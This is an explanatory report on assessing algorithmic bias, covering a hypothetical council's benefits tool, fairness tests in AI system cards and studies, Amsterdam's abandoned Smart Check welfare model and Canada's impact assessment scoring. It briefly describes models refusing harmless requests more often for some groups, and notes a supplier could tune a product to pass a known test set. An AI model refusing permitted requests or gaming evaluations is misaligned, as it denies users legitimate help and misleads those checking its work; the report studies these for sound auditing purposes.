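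The draft's scope covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias that results from design choices. The June 2025 outline that Davenport presented included requirements for managing bias alongside other risks, a process for assessing bias in datasets, measures of bias, and methods for reducing bias or its effects. The drafters were still asking for help with the measures then, and they may have changed the outline since. Neither the scope nor the outline mentions a maximum gap between groups, so the council probably couldn't use a certificate to answer its question about 5 points.

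The scope also refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. Written equality goals therefore matter more, because a supplier whose specification never mentions language groups might have little reason under the standard to look for a gap between them. *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies have the ability and legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. That is a fair concern about who decides what counts as unacceptable bias, but a common method for assessing data would still make suppliers' claims easier to compare.

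### Reopening the document

The signed record describes one version of the tool, used in one way on one population. The council should list the events that require a new review and name a person responsible for noticing each one.

| Event | What the council does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, its settings or where it runs | Repeats the tests before switching over |
| The council changes the form or the entitlement rules | Runs the tool in shadow mode on new applications first |
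| A new group of applicants arrives, such as refugees | Adds the group to the list and reads its first 50 applications |
| Another department wants to use the scores, for example to look for fraud | Starts a new assessment, because being picked would now be a burden |
| Advice centres report several similar complaints | Reads the cases within a week and can suspend the tool |
| The gap over the past 12 months exceeds 5 points | Suspends the tool unless the head of benefits can show that the figure is wrong |
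| None of these has happened for a year | Reviews the goals anyway |

The council needs to measure the gap over 12 months because only about 33 entitled non-native speakers apply each month, which gives a monthly gap a margin of error of more than 14 points. A council that reacted to every bad month would keep suspending a good tool, and its staff would soon ignore the warnings. The council can still set a monthly alarm at 15 points to catch a sudden fault.

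After launch, the council also loses some of the evidence it used in its tests, because caseworkers no longer decide the applications that the tool picks for fast approval. Without those decisions, the council doesn't know how many of these applicants were entitled and can't calculate the true positive rate. It should ask caseworkers to assess a random sample of fast approvals after payment, without any consequences for the applicants. The Commission must publish guidance to help suppliers plan how to monitor high-risk systems after sale, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin.

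## Goals for general-purpose models and the products built on them

The invented council could write goals for its hardship tool because it knew who would apply, what they stood to gain and how long they already waited. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, knows none of this. One customer may use the model to write bedtime stories and another to sort job applications. Until someone builds a product, the developer has no groups of applicants to compare and no existing process to compare the model with.

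Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can sensibly prescribe outcomes, such as a minimum ratio between selection rates, for a general-purpose model. They propose rules about process instead, covering what each company should find out and disclose.

Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its developer can measure this gap, but cannot say how large a gap is tolerable without knowing how the software will be used. In a dictation app, the mistakes are an annoyance the speaker can correct, but in a courtroom they can enter the official record and affect the judgment.

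Removing bias from a general-purpose model before release only partly solves the problem. Researchers don't yet know how far bias in the model carries over into the products that companies build from it. Removing bias can also make the model worse at some useful tasks. Raman and colleagues point out that a model trained never to produce racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

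Usually a developer trains the model, a software company builds a product on it, and an organisation such as the council uses the product. Under the EU AI Act, the software company would normally be the provider of that product and the council its deployer. Raman and colleagues use "deployer" more broadly, for anyone who builds a model into a product or into their own work, so the duties they propose for deployers could fall on either the software company or the council.

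### What the model's developer can write down

A developer can start by listing the uses it intended and the uses it excludes. "We have not tested this model for ranking job applicants" helps a recruiter more than "use responsibly". But exclusions can protect the developer more than the public. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a provider that clearly rules out high-risk uses has no duty to help a customer who goes ahead anyway. If a developer excludes recruitment but sells to recruitment firms, the exclusion mostly shifts the blame to those firms.

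The developer can also describe the training data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. The descriptions that accompany new models tend to be brief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data as diverse and says that the company filtered it, partly to reduce personal information. The council couldn't tell from this whether the model had learned from many letters by people writing in their second language. Even a full list of sources might not be enough, because nobody can yet reliably predict from the data how a model will treat a particular group.

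Tests are therefore more useful than lists of data, and a developer can run several kinds without knowing the final product:

- *Stereotyping.* The developer checks whether the model makes assumptions about people, or changes its answers, because of a name or another sign of group membership.
- *Answer quality.* It puts the same questions to the model in several languages and dialects and compares the share of correct answers.
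- *Refusals.* It counts how often the model declines harmless requests from or about each group. A model might refuse a question about safe sex more often when the user mentions being gay, for example.

The developer could set a limit for each of these before testing, as Microsoft's 2022 standard required its product teams to do for quality of service.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A system card is a document in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a new model. In the card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports a test of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. The user gives a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the answers for the two names differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. If Brian got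 a story about a boy who becomes king and Ashley got one about a girl who waits for a prince, that would presumably count.

OpenAI tests its models with more than 600 prompts, which it chose because GPT-4o-mini, an earlier small model, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI says these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate of harmful differences in normal use. A rate of 5% on the test would be published as 0.5%. This estimate assumes that the factor of ten still holds for a new model, whose weaknesses may differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

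The test compares only men's and women's names, although OpenAI's earlier research with the same method also covered four racial groups. Because the test rates differences between answers, it also can't detect a stereotype that appears in both, such as when Brian and Ashley both get the story about the girl who waits for a prince.

OpenAI shows the stereotyping results in a chart but states no consequence for a poor score, such as a delayed release. By contrast, on a virology test in the same document, it treats a score of 31%, roughly that of a strong human expert, as a sign that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, and partly because of results like this, OpenAI put the model in a category that requires extra safeguards. It could do something similar for stereotyping.

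OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also had a section on first-person fairness. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, has nine chapters before its assessment of catastrophic risks, and none of them is a bias chapter. OpenAI may still run the fairness test internally, but customers can't compare the two models on it unless OpenAI publishes the result.

The Astra card contains results that OpenAI could break down by group. The company reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but not whether the improvement is the same across groups. It also reports only a single score, 64.7 after adjusting for length, on a test of answers to health professionals. OpenAI tests answers to users under 18 separately, but it checks them against stricter safety rules and doesn't compare their quality with the answers adults get.

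Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states an equality goal more directly. It says Claude should treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. To test this, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compared the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of cases, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. This is close to a proper equality goal, since an outsider could repeat the test and dispute the result. But the test covers only how models handle political arguments, so it can't show whether conservative and socialist users would get equally good help with other tasks, such as a tax return.

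Another system card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a standard stereotyping test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), and compares the new models with earlier ones. In the summary, Anthropic reports that both models respond much like earlier ones to prompts about bias and integrity, and rarely refuse harmless requests. "Similar to our previous models" is a weak standard, as "no worse than before" would be for the council, because the new result is acceptable only if the earlier one was.

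### How the standard stereotyping test works

Alicia Parrish and colleagues released BBQ in 2021. It consists of short multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, covering age, disability, religion and six other characteristics. An invented question in the same style shows how it works:

> A 25-year-old and a 78-year-old were standing at a cash machine. Who was having trouble using it?

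The possible answers are the 25-year-old, the 78-year-old, and "can't be determined". The last one is correct, because the text contains no evidence either way. A model that picks the 78-year-old has relied on a stereotype.

A second version adds that the 78-year-old had to show the 25-year-old which button to press. The correct answer is now the 25-year-old, and a model that still picks the 78-year-old is relying on the stereotype despite the evidence. Other versions swap the two people or reverse the question, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the person who comes first.

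Researchers calculate a bias score for the questions without evidence:

> bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 of these questions and correctly answers "can't tell" to 950 of them. In the other 50 cases it names someone, and 40 of those answers fit the stereotype. The second part of the formula is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the bias score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%. A score of zero means that the model's guesses fit the stereotype as often as they go against it, and a negative score means that they go against it more often.

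The model got its good score of 3% mainly by declining to guess. When it did guess, it followed the stereotype four times out of five. When an employer asks a model to pick ten people from 200 applications, the model has to choose someone. The applications also don't ask directly about age or ethnic origin, but they include names, gaps in employment and the names of universities. The model may weigh these differently for different people without ever stating a stereotype.

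The BBQ questions have also been public for years, so a new model may have seen them in training. They are in English and reflect stereotypes common in the United States, while a European council would worry about other groups. A good score is weak support for using a model for shortlisting, though a bad one is strong reason for concern.

### Changing only the name

A more direct way to test a model's decisions is to give it the same case twice and change only the details that indicate group membership. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview job applicants, and varied the applicants' apparent race and sex.

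Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove differences between groups. Karvonen and Marks made the hiring task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, even with the instruction against discrimination. A developer that tested only the simple version would have missed the problem, and so would an employer who relied on the developer's test.

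The differences favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. An employer whose goal limited only how far Black applicants or women could fall behind would have met that goal while treating White applicants and men worse because of their race or sex. Goals for language models should limit the gap in both directions.

Karvonen and Marks also brought the differences below 2.5% by identifying and neutralising the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex. A company that rents a model over the internet can change the model's instructions but not its internals, so the developer has to make this correction.

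Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a larger study, on medicine, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They took 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and wrote 32 versions of each with identical symptoms. One version gave no social information, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or on a high income. Nine language models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how to treat these patients.

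The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. An overall score for stereotyping would not distinguish the harm of an unnecessary mental health assessment from the harm of a missing scan.

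Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The prompts also stated the patient's group plainly or signalled it through chosen details, whereas real records are less clear. But an organisation can easily repeat the tests on a current model, using its own cases.

### The case for disclosure, and its limits

Raman and colleagues argue that gathering information can itself reduce discrimination. A company that has to publish its results by group can't easily avoid looking at them, and bad publicity sometimes leads to change. They cite audits that exposed racial disparities in predictive policing, after which some police forces suspended or changed the systems.

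They also want developers to disclose which companies use their models and for what. If a hiring product discriminates, its maker and the model's developer can blame each other. An outsider who can see the whole chain has a better chance of finding the cause. Disclosure would also expose repeated rejections that no single employer can see. If twenty employers use products built on the same model, all twenty may reject an applicant whom the model underrates, each believing it made its own decision.

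Companies that deploy models would disclose how they use them, which groups their users belong to and how the product adapts to each user. Disclosing how the product adapts matters because personalisation and stereotyping can look alike. A chatbot may give a user better answers if it remembers that she is a nurse, but it is stereotyping her if it guesses her job from her first name.

No single kind of test would be enough. Developers usually run benchmarks such as BBQ, which uses made-up questions, before release. Incident reports come from real users after release, but people can report only harms they notice. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests run before and after release, on real and artificial data, by the company and by outsiders.

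They acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Only a handful of audits have clearly changed a company's behaviour, and transparency without a way to obtain redress may achieve nothing. Collecting data on users' ethnic origin or sexuality can endanger people such as undocumented migrants, especially under a hostile government. Heavy reporting duties would favour the largest companies, which can afford them. The proposal doesn't currently call for developers to disclose their training data or methods, because companies treat these as trade secrets and researchers couldn't yet interpret them well.

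Their central claim, that developers can't set limits on outcomes without knowing the context, seems too generous to developers, who can already predict some uses. OpenAI tests its models on health questions because it knows that people ask them, so it could also set a limit on how much worse the answers may be for any group of patients. The claim is much stronger for unusual or new products. A reasonable rule would require developers to set equality goals for a job once they promote a model for it.

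### What is left for the organisation that uses the product

Whatever the developer publishes, the council remains responsible for its own decisions. The work could divide like this:

| | Model developer | Company that builds the product | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lists the uses it tested and those it excludes | Describes the product's task | Writes equality goals for its own use |
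| Data | Summarises the training data | Describes any extra training and the standing instructions it gives the model | Supplies past cases for tests |
| Tests | Stereotyping, answer quality and refusals, by group | The product's task, on cases from several customers | Its own prompts, cases and staff |
| Changes | Announces new versions and keeps old ones available for a time | Warns customers before it switches | Repeats its tests |

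Suppose the invented council's supplier offers a second product, in which a general-purpose language model summarises each application in the ordinary queue so that caseworkers can read it faster. If a summary leaves out a rent demand that the applicant attached, the caseworker may write to ask for it, and the applicant waits longer. The council could write this goal:

> When we change only the applicant's name, the rate at which summaries leave out facts that affect entitlement will differ by no more than 3 percentage points between names typical of native speakers and names typical of non-native speakers. The head of benefits will not switch the product on if it misses this goal.

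To test it, caseworkers take 300 past applications and list the important facts in each one. The product then summarises every application twice, once with each kind of name. Suppose that in 33 cases only the summary with the non-native speaker's name omits an important fact, and in 9 cases only the summary with the native speaker's name does. The difference is 24 cases out of 300, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the product misses the goal. The 9 cases in the other direction probably arose because a language model can produce a different summary each time. The council should run each version several times to separate this variation from the effect of the name.

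Tests have to use the same settings as staff will, including the product's standing instructions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published instructions that told one of its models to keep its answers socially unbiased. A supplier can easily add such an instruction, but the hiring study is a good reason to test whether it works with the council's own prompts.

Changing names isn't enough, because real applications from non-native speakers may also contain unusual phrasing or documents in another language. Raman and colleagues warn that artificial changes can produce absurd test cases, and mention a benchmark question that confused nationality with race. The council should also compare summaries of real letters from both groups with the caseworkers' lists of facts. This comparison is less controlled, because the letters differ in many ways, but it is closer to what applicants will experience.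 Banks face similar work, and Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge has funded a toolkit for checking language models in finance.

Frequent updates make this harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A model can also change under the same name. In the Astra card, OpenAI says its scores for older models may come from versions later than those it launched, and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The council would need almost 11 months of new applications to test its hardship tool in shadow mode, and a language model could be several versions out of date by then.

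The council needs a test that it can repeat in a day or two. It can save the 300 pairs of applications with the caseworkers' lists, require the supplier to name the exact model version in the contract, and repeat the test before accepting a new version. It should not share the pairs with the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the product to do well only on those applications.

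## How Amsterdam documented, tested and abandoned a welfare screening tool

Amsterdam has already done most of what the invented council plans to do. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that picked out benefit applications for investigation. The city measured how its caseworkers did the same job, consulted benefit recipients, chose a fairness measure and tested for bias. It tried the model on real applications in 2023 and stopped the project that November.

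Unlike the council's tool, Smart Check selected people for a burdensome investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, and payments could be late in the meantime. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The story came out of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

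Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes four aims that journalists found in the city's internal documents: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Neither the city's accounts nor the journalists' mention a maximum gap between groups beyond which the city would have ended the project.

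### The assessments and the objections

The city completed a lot of paperwork. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry on Smart Check, lists these documents:

- a data protection impact assessment;
- a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, known by its Dutch initials IAMA;
- an artificial intelligence impact assessment;
- a quick scan of information security;
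- an ethical guide.

The team also used a framework from the national Court of Auditors and consulted the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. City staff had presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and answered questions at further meetings. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, saw too little democratic control over the city's algorithms, and thought the city would be processing a lot of personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications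 at about 3%.

The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right, but the 3% figure is an argument about proportionality, which removing variables does not address. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page promoting the city's work with citizens, describes the advice as "valuable input" and leaves out that the advice was to stop.

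The elected city council had even less influence. Its members first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

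The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. One was that the label, "worth investigating", was a judgement by city staff. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned any bias the staff had.

The other problem was the mix of cases. The city had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged only about 7% of people. A model can look much better on the first mix than on the second. Suppose it finds half of the cases that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest:

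| | 500 of 1,000 cases deserve investigation | 70 of 1,000 cases deserve investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 250 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 38% | 89% |

In practice, Smart Check's flags were not as bad as those in the last column, but the arithmetic shows why a threshold that suits the training data may flag far too many ordinary applicants.

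### The first model's results

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

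Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

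The table also lets readers calculate what share of each group the city considered worth investigating. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not deserve investigation. For non-Dutch applicants, the false positive share of 17.68% divided by the rate of 43.88% is 0.40, so the city had marked the other 60% as worth investigating. For Dutch applicants, it had marked 47%. Both shares are far above the 7% in ordinary practice, so the table is better evidence of how the model's treatment of the two groups differed than of how many ordinary applicants it would flag.

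The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group that is wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people. If 10% of every group is needlessly investigated, the groups carry the burden equally. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered it a measure of the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

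The false positive share is easier to calculate too, because staff need to check only the people whom the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many of the others deserved investigation.

But even when the false positive share is equal, innocent people in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in another. With the base rates above, 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had done nothing that deserved investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of each whole group, it would flag 25% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants (10 out of 40) and 19% of the innocent Dutch ones (10 out of 53). The non-Dutch applicants would still have reason to complain. The measure also doesn't show how strong the evidence is against the people flagged, as the false discovery rate would have.

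### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project if the bias remained, so it changed how much each training case counted. Among cases marked as worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases.

As an invented example, suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants and 470 of 1,000 Western applicants carry the mark. If each marked non-Western case counts as 0.89 of a case and each marked Western case as 1.14, each group has a weighted total of about 535 marked cases. The model is then less likely to treat a feature as suspicious just because it is common among non-Western applicants. This weighting is sensible if biased investigators caused the original difference, but it makes the training data less accurate if the difference was real.

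In tests, Western and non-Western applicants now had nearly the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in the city's internal tests. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took the result as permission to continue.

After reweighting, the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged wrongly, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

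Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports argues that the wider false discovery gap was mathematically unavoidable. It says that when base rates differ between groups, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, in selection rates or in both.

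The theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues prove only that equality on certain combinations of measures is impossible when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. They don't prove that moving towards equality on one measure always means moving away from it on another.

The definitions of the measures lead to this formula, in which p is the base rate, FDR the false discovery rate and TPR the true positive rate:

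> false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same false positive rate and the same false discovery rate, but only if their true positive rates differ. The model would then find a larger share of the real problems in one group than in the other.

A better model could also narrow every gap at once. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 470 of 1,000 Dutch applicants deserve investigation. The model finds 60% of these cases in each group and wrongly flags 100 non-Dutch and 95 Dutch applicants.

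| Measure | Gap in Amsterdam's first model | Gap in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 points | 8.3 points |
| True positive rate | 14.8 points | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |

The invented model manages this by making fewer mistakes, which usually requires better information about applicants. Reweighting adds no information, so a trade-off in Amsterdam was likely, and the journalists are right that one happened. The difference between a likely trade-off and an unavoidable one still matters, because a team that finds a gap and believes any improvement must do equal damage elsewhere has little reason to look for better data. No theorem requires a correction for nationality to harm parents, either. It did in this model, and the city could have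 discovered that by testing for it.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city let Smart Check process nearly 1,600 live applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. Under the procedure in the register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much.

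The bias reappeared, but against different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers, but the journalists could not explain why the model now showed it.

The city and the journalists disagree about much of the rest.

| Aim | Lighthouse Reports on the pilot | Open Research Amsterdam on the city's evaluation |
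|---|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | Investigations mostly increased | Does not mention the number |
| A higher share justified | Hardly any change | Fewer false positives |
| No bias against vulnerable groups | New biases against women and Dutch applicants | Inconclusive |
| Better than caseworkers | No better | Appeared to perform better |

The two accounts can't both be right about false positives if they use the same comparison. If investigations increased and the share that were justified hardly changed, the number of unjustified investigations must have gone up. The journalists also offer a plausible explanation, since they think the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. That would have been easy to fix by raising the threshold, unlike the bias.

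It is unclear what the city compared the model with, because accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which made a comparison with caseworkers impossible. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time.

The city had some reason to call its findings on bias "inconclusive", because a relative difference such as 22% does not show whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 2.2 points with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so chance could easily explain it. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

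#### How far to trust the figures

The journalists never saw individual records, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. They sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals for eight groupings by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like it. The journalists had to trust the organisation they were investigating, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

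They were more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Sources even give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023, Open Research Amsterdam says April to August, and the register lists April to July, with September as the end date for the algorithm. This leaves it unclear which applicants the model was used to screen.

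### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports dates the final shelving to autumn 2024.)

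Groot Wassink said the city abandoned the tool because it could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No test can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing.

The city had only just begun to decide how certain it needed to be. The local audit office had recommended that the city executive itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and discuss with the elected council how sure it should be that an algorithm was free of bias. The executive accepted this in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of 10 October that does not name Smart Check, but by then the pilot was over. The alderman would have had a clearer basis for his decision, whatever he decided, if the city had agreed on a limit and a margin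 of error in advance.

### What the public register still claims

According to the register entry, the Smart Check model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", including age, country of birth and nationality. The entry also states that the model assesses applications better than staff do and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations.

These claims probably rest on the tests of the reweighted model, and before the pilot they fairly summarized what the city believed. But they were still in the entry when the city last changed it, on 10 September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project. The entry marks the algorithm as out of use but gives no pilot results and no reason for the decision. It still contains the city's promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents. The entry would mislead an official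 elsewhere who consulted the register for a model to copy.

### Did the documents work?

Amsterdam's documentation and testing arguably worked. The city committed itself to avoiding bias, measured it, and gave up the project when the results were bad, even though it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Rotterdam used a biased fraud model until after journalists had begun investigating it, and told them it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's records also let outsiders check its work, and the journalists found a bias against parents that the city had missed.

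On the other reading, the assessments, approvals and reweighting gave false assurance that Smart Check was ready, and the city then used it on people applying for a minimum income. De Zwart complains that officials had used every recommended tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had advised them to stop 20 months before they did.

The evidence partly supports both. Measuring outcomes by group stopped the project, with help from political pressure, whereas the impact assessments and the experts who approved the project did not. The city could also have learned most of what the pilot showed without affecting anyone, by running the reweighted model on new applications in shadow mode and having staff check the flagged cases without consequences, as they had for the first model. The council members' argument about proportionality did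 not depend on a pilot.

De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a model could still discriminate, but its mistakes would harm people much less than an investigation does.

### Back to the caseworkers

When the city dropped Smart Check, it returned to a process that it had analysed and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

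Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the elected council, describes how the welfare department tries to prevent bias in its decisions. A second employee checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. In three years it had received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, and since 2020 it had recorded the word "discrimination" in only four. Those safeguards may well help, but they would not show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often than men, which the city found out only because it was testing a model.

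## What published assessments contain and whether they change decisions

Few organisations publish as much as Amsterdam, whose records let outsiders follow the city from its first assessment to its decision to stop. The available documents and studies still provide good evidence that many organisations write little or nothing by way of an equality assessment, and that much of what the others write is vague. Evidence that assessments lead organisations to change their systems comes mainly from individual cases, and hardly anyone has measured whether people then face less discrimination.

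### How Canada scores its systems

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, federal departments answer 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about their measures to reduce them. A system can score up to 169 risk points, including 55 for its data and 52 for its effects on people and the environment. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A score of up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions.

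A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for safeguards deducts 15% from its risk points. For example, a system with 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the minimum for the deduction, the risk total falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

Departments answer several questions about affected groups, including whether the project serves groups that face barriers to equal treatment, whether it affects people with disabilities, how the algorithm uses protected characteristics, and how well the system works for people with different combinations of characteristics. They also record whom they consulted and whether anyone raised concerns. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how the Treasury Board has revised the questions and scoring several times since 2019. In 2023, the Board added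 questions about effects on particular groups.

Equality has limited influence on the impact level because all the points go into one total. A system with the maximum 52 points for its effects and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". In practice, such a harmful system would also score points in other areas, but using a single total has the same weakness as averaging across rights.

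A bigger problem is that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. A department that has never looked into a risk therefore scores as if the risk were small. The judges in Bridges treated that kind of ignorance as a failure. The rule is sensible for questions about safeguards, because it gives the department no credit for measures it can't confirm.

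Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the second version. If a department drops a project after the first version, the public may never see the assessment. The published collection therefore probably leaves out some of the cases where an assessment had the most effect.

### A completed example from Canada

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, had published seven of these assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. It has also published an equality analysis and a peer review summary for a tool that sorts work permit applications from people aged 18 to 35. The tool follows fixed rules written by staff and uses no AI, but Canada's directive still covers it. Like the invented council's tool, it picks out simple applications and refuses nobody. The applications it picks out automatically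 pass the eligibility check, while officers check the rest. An officer makes the final decision in every case.

IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* reports that women made 52% of the applications in the department's 2023 test data and 48% of those in the fast group, and it calls these profiles "very similar". The shares of women and of men whom the tool picked are more useful, and readers can calculate them from the same table.

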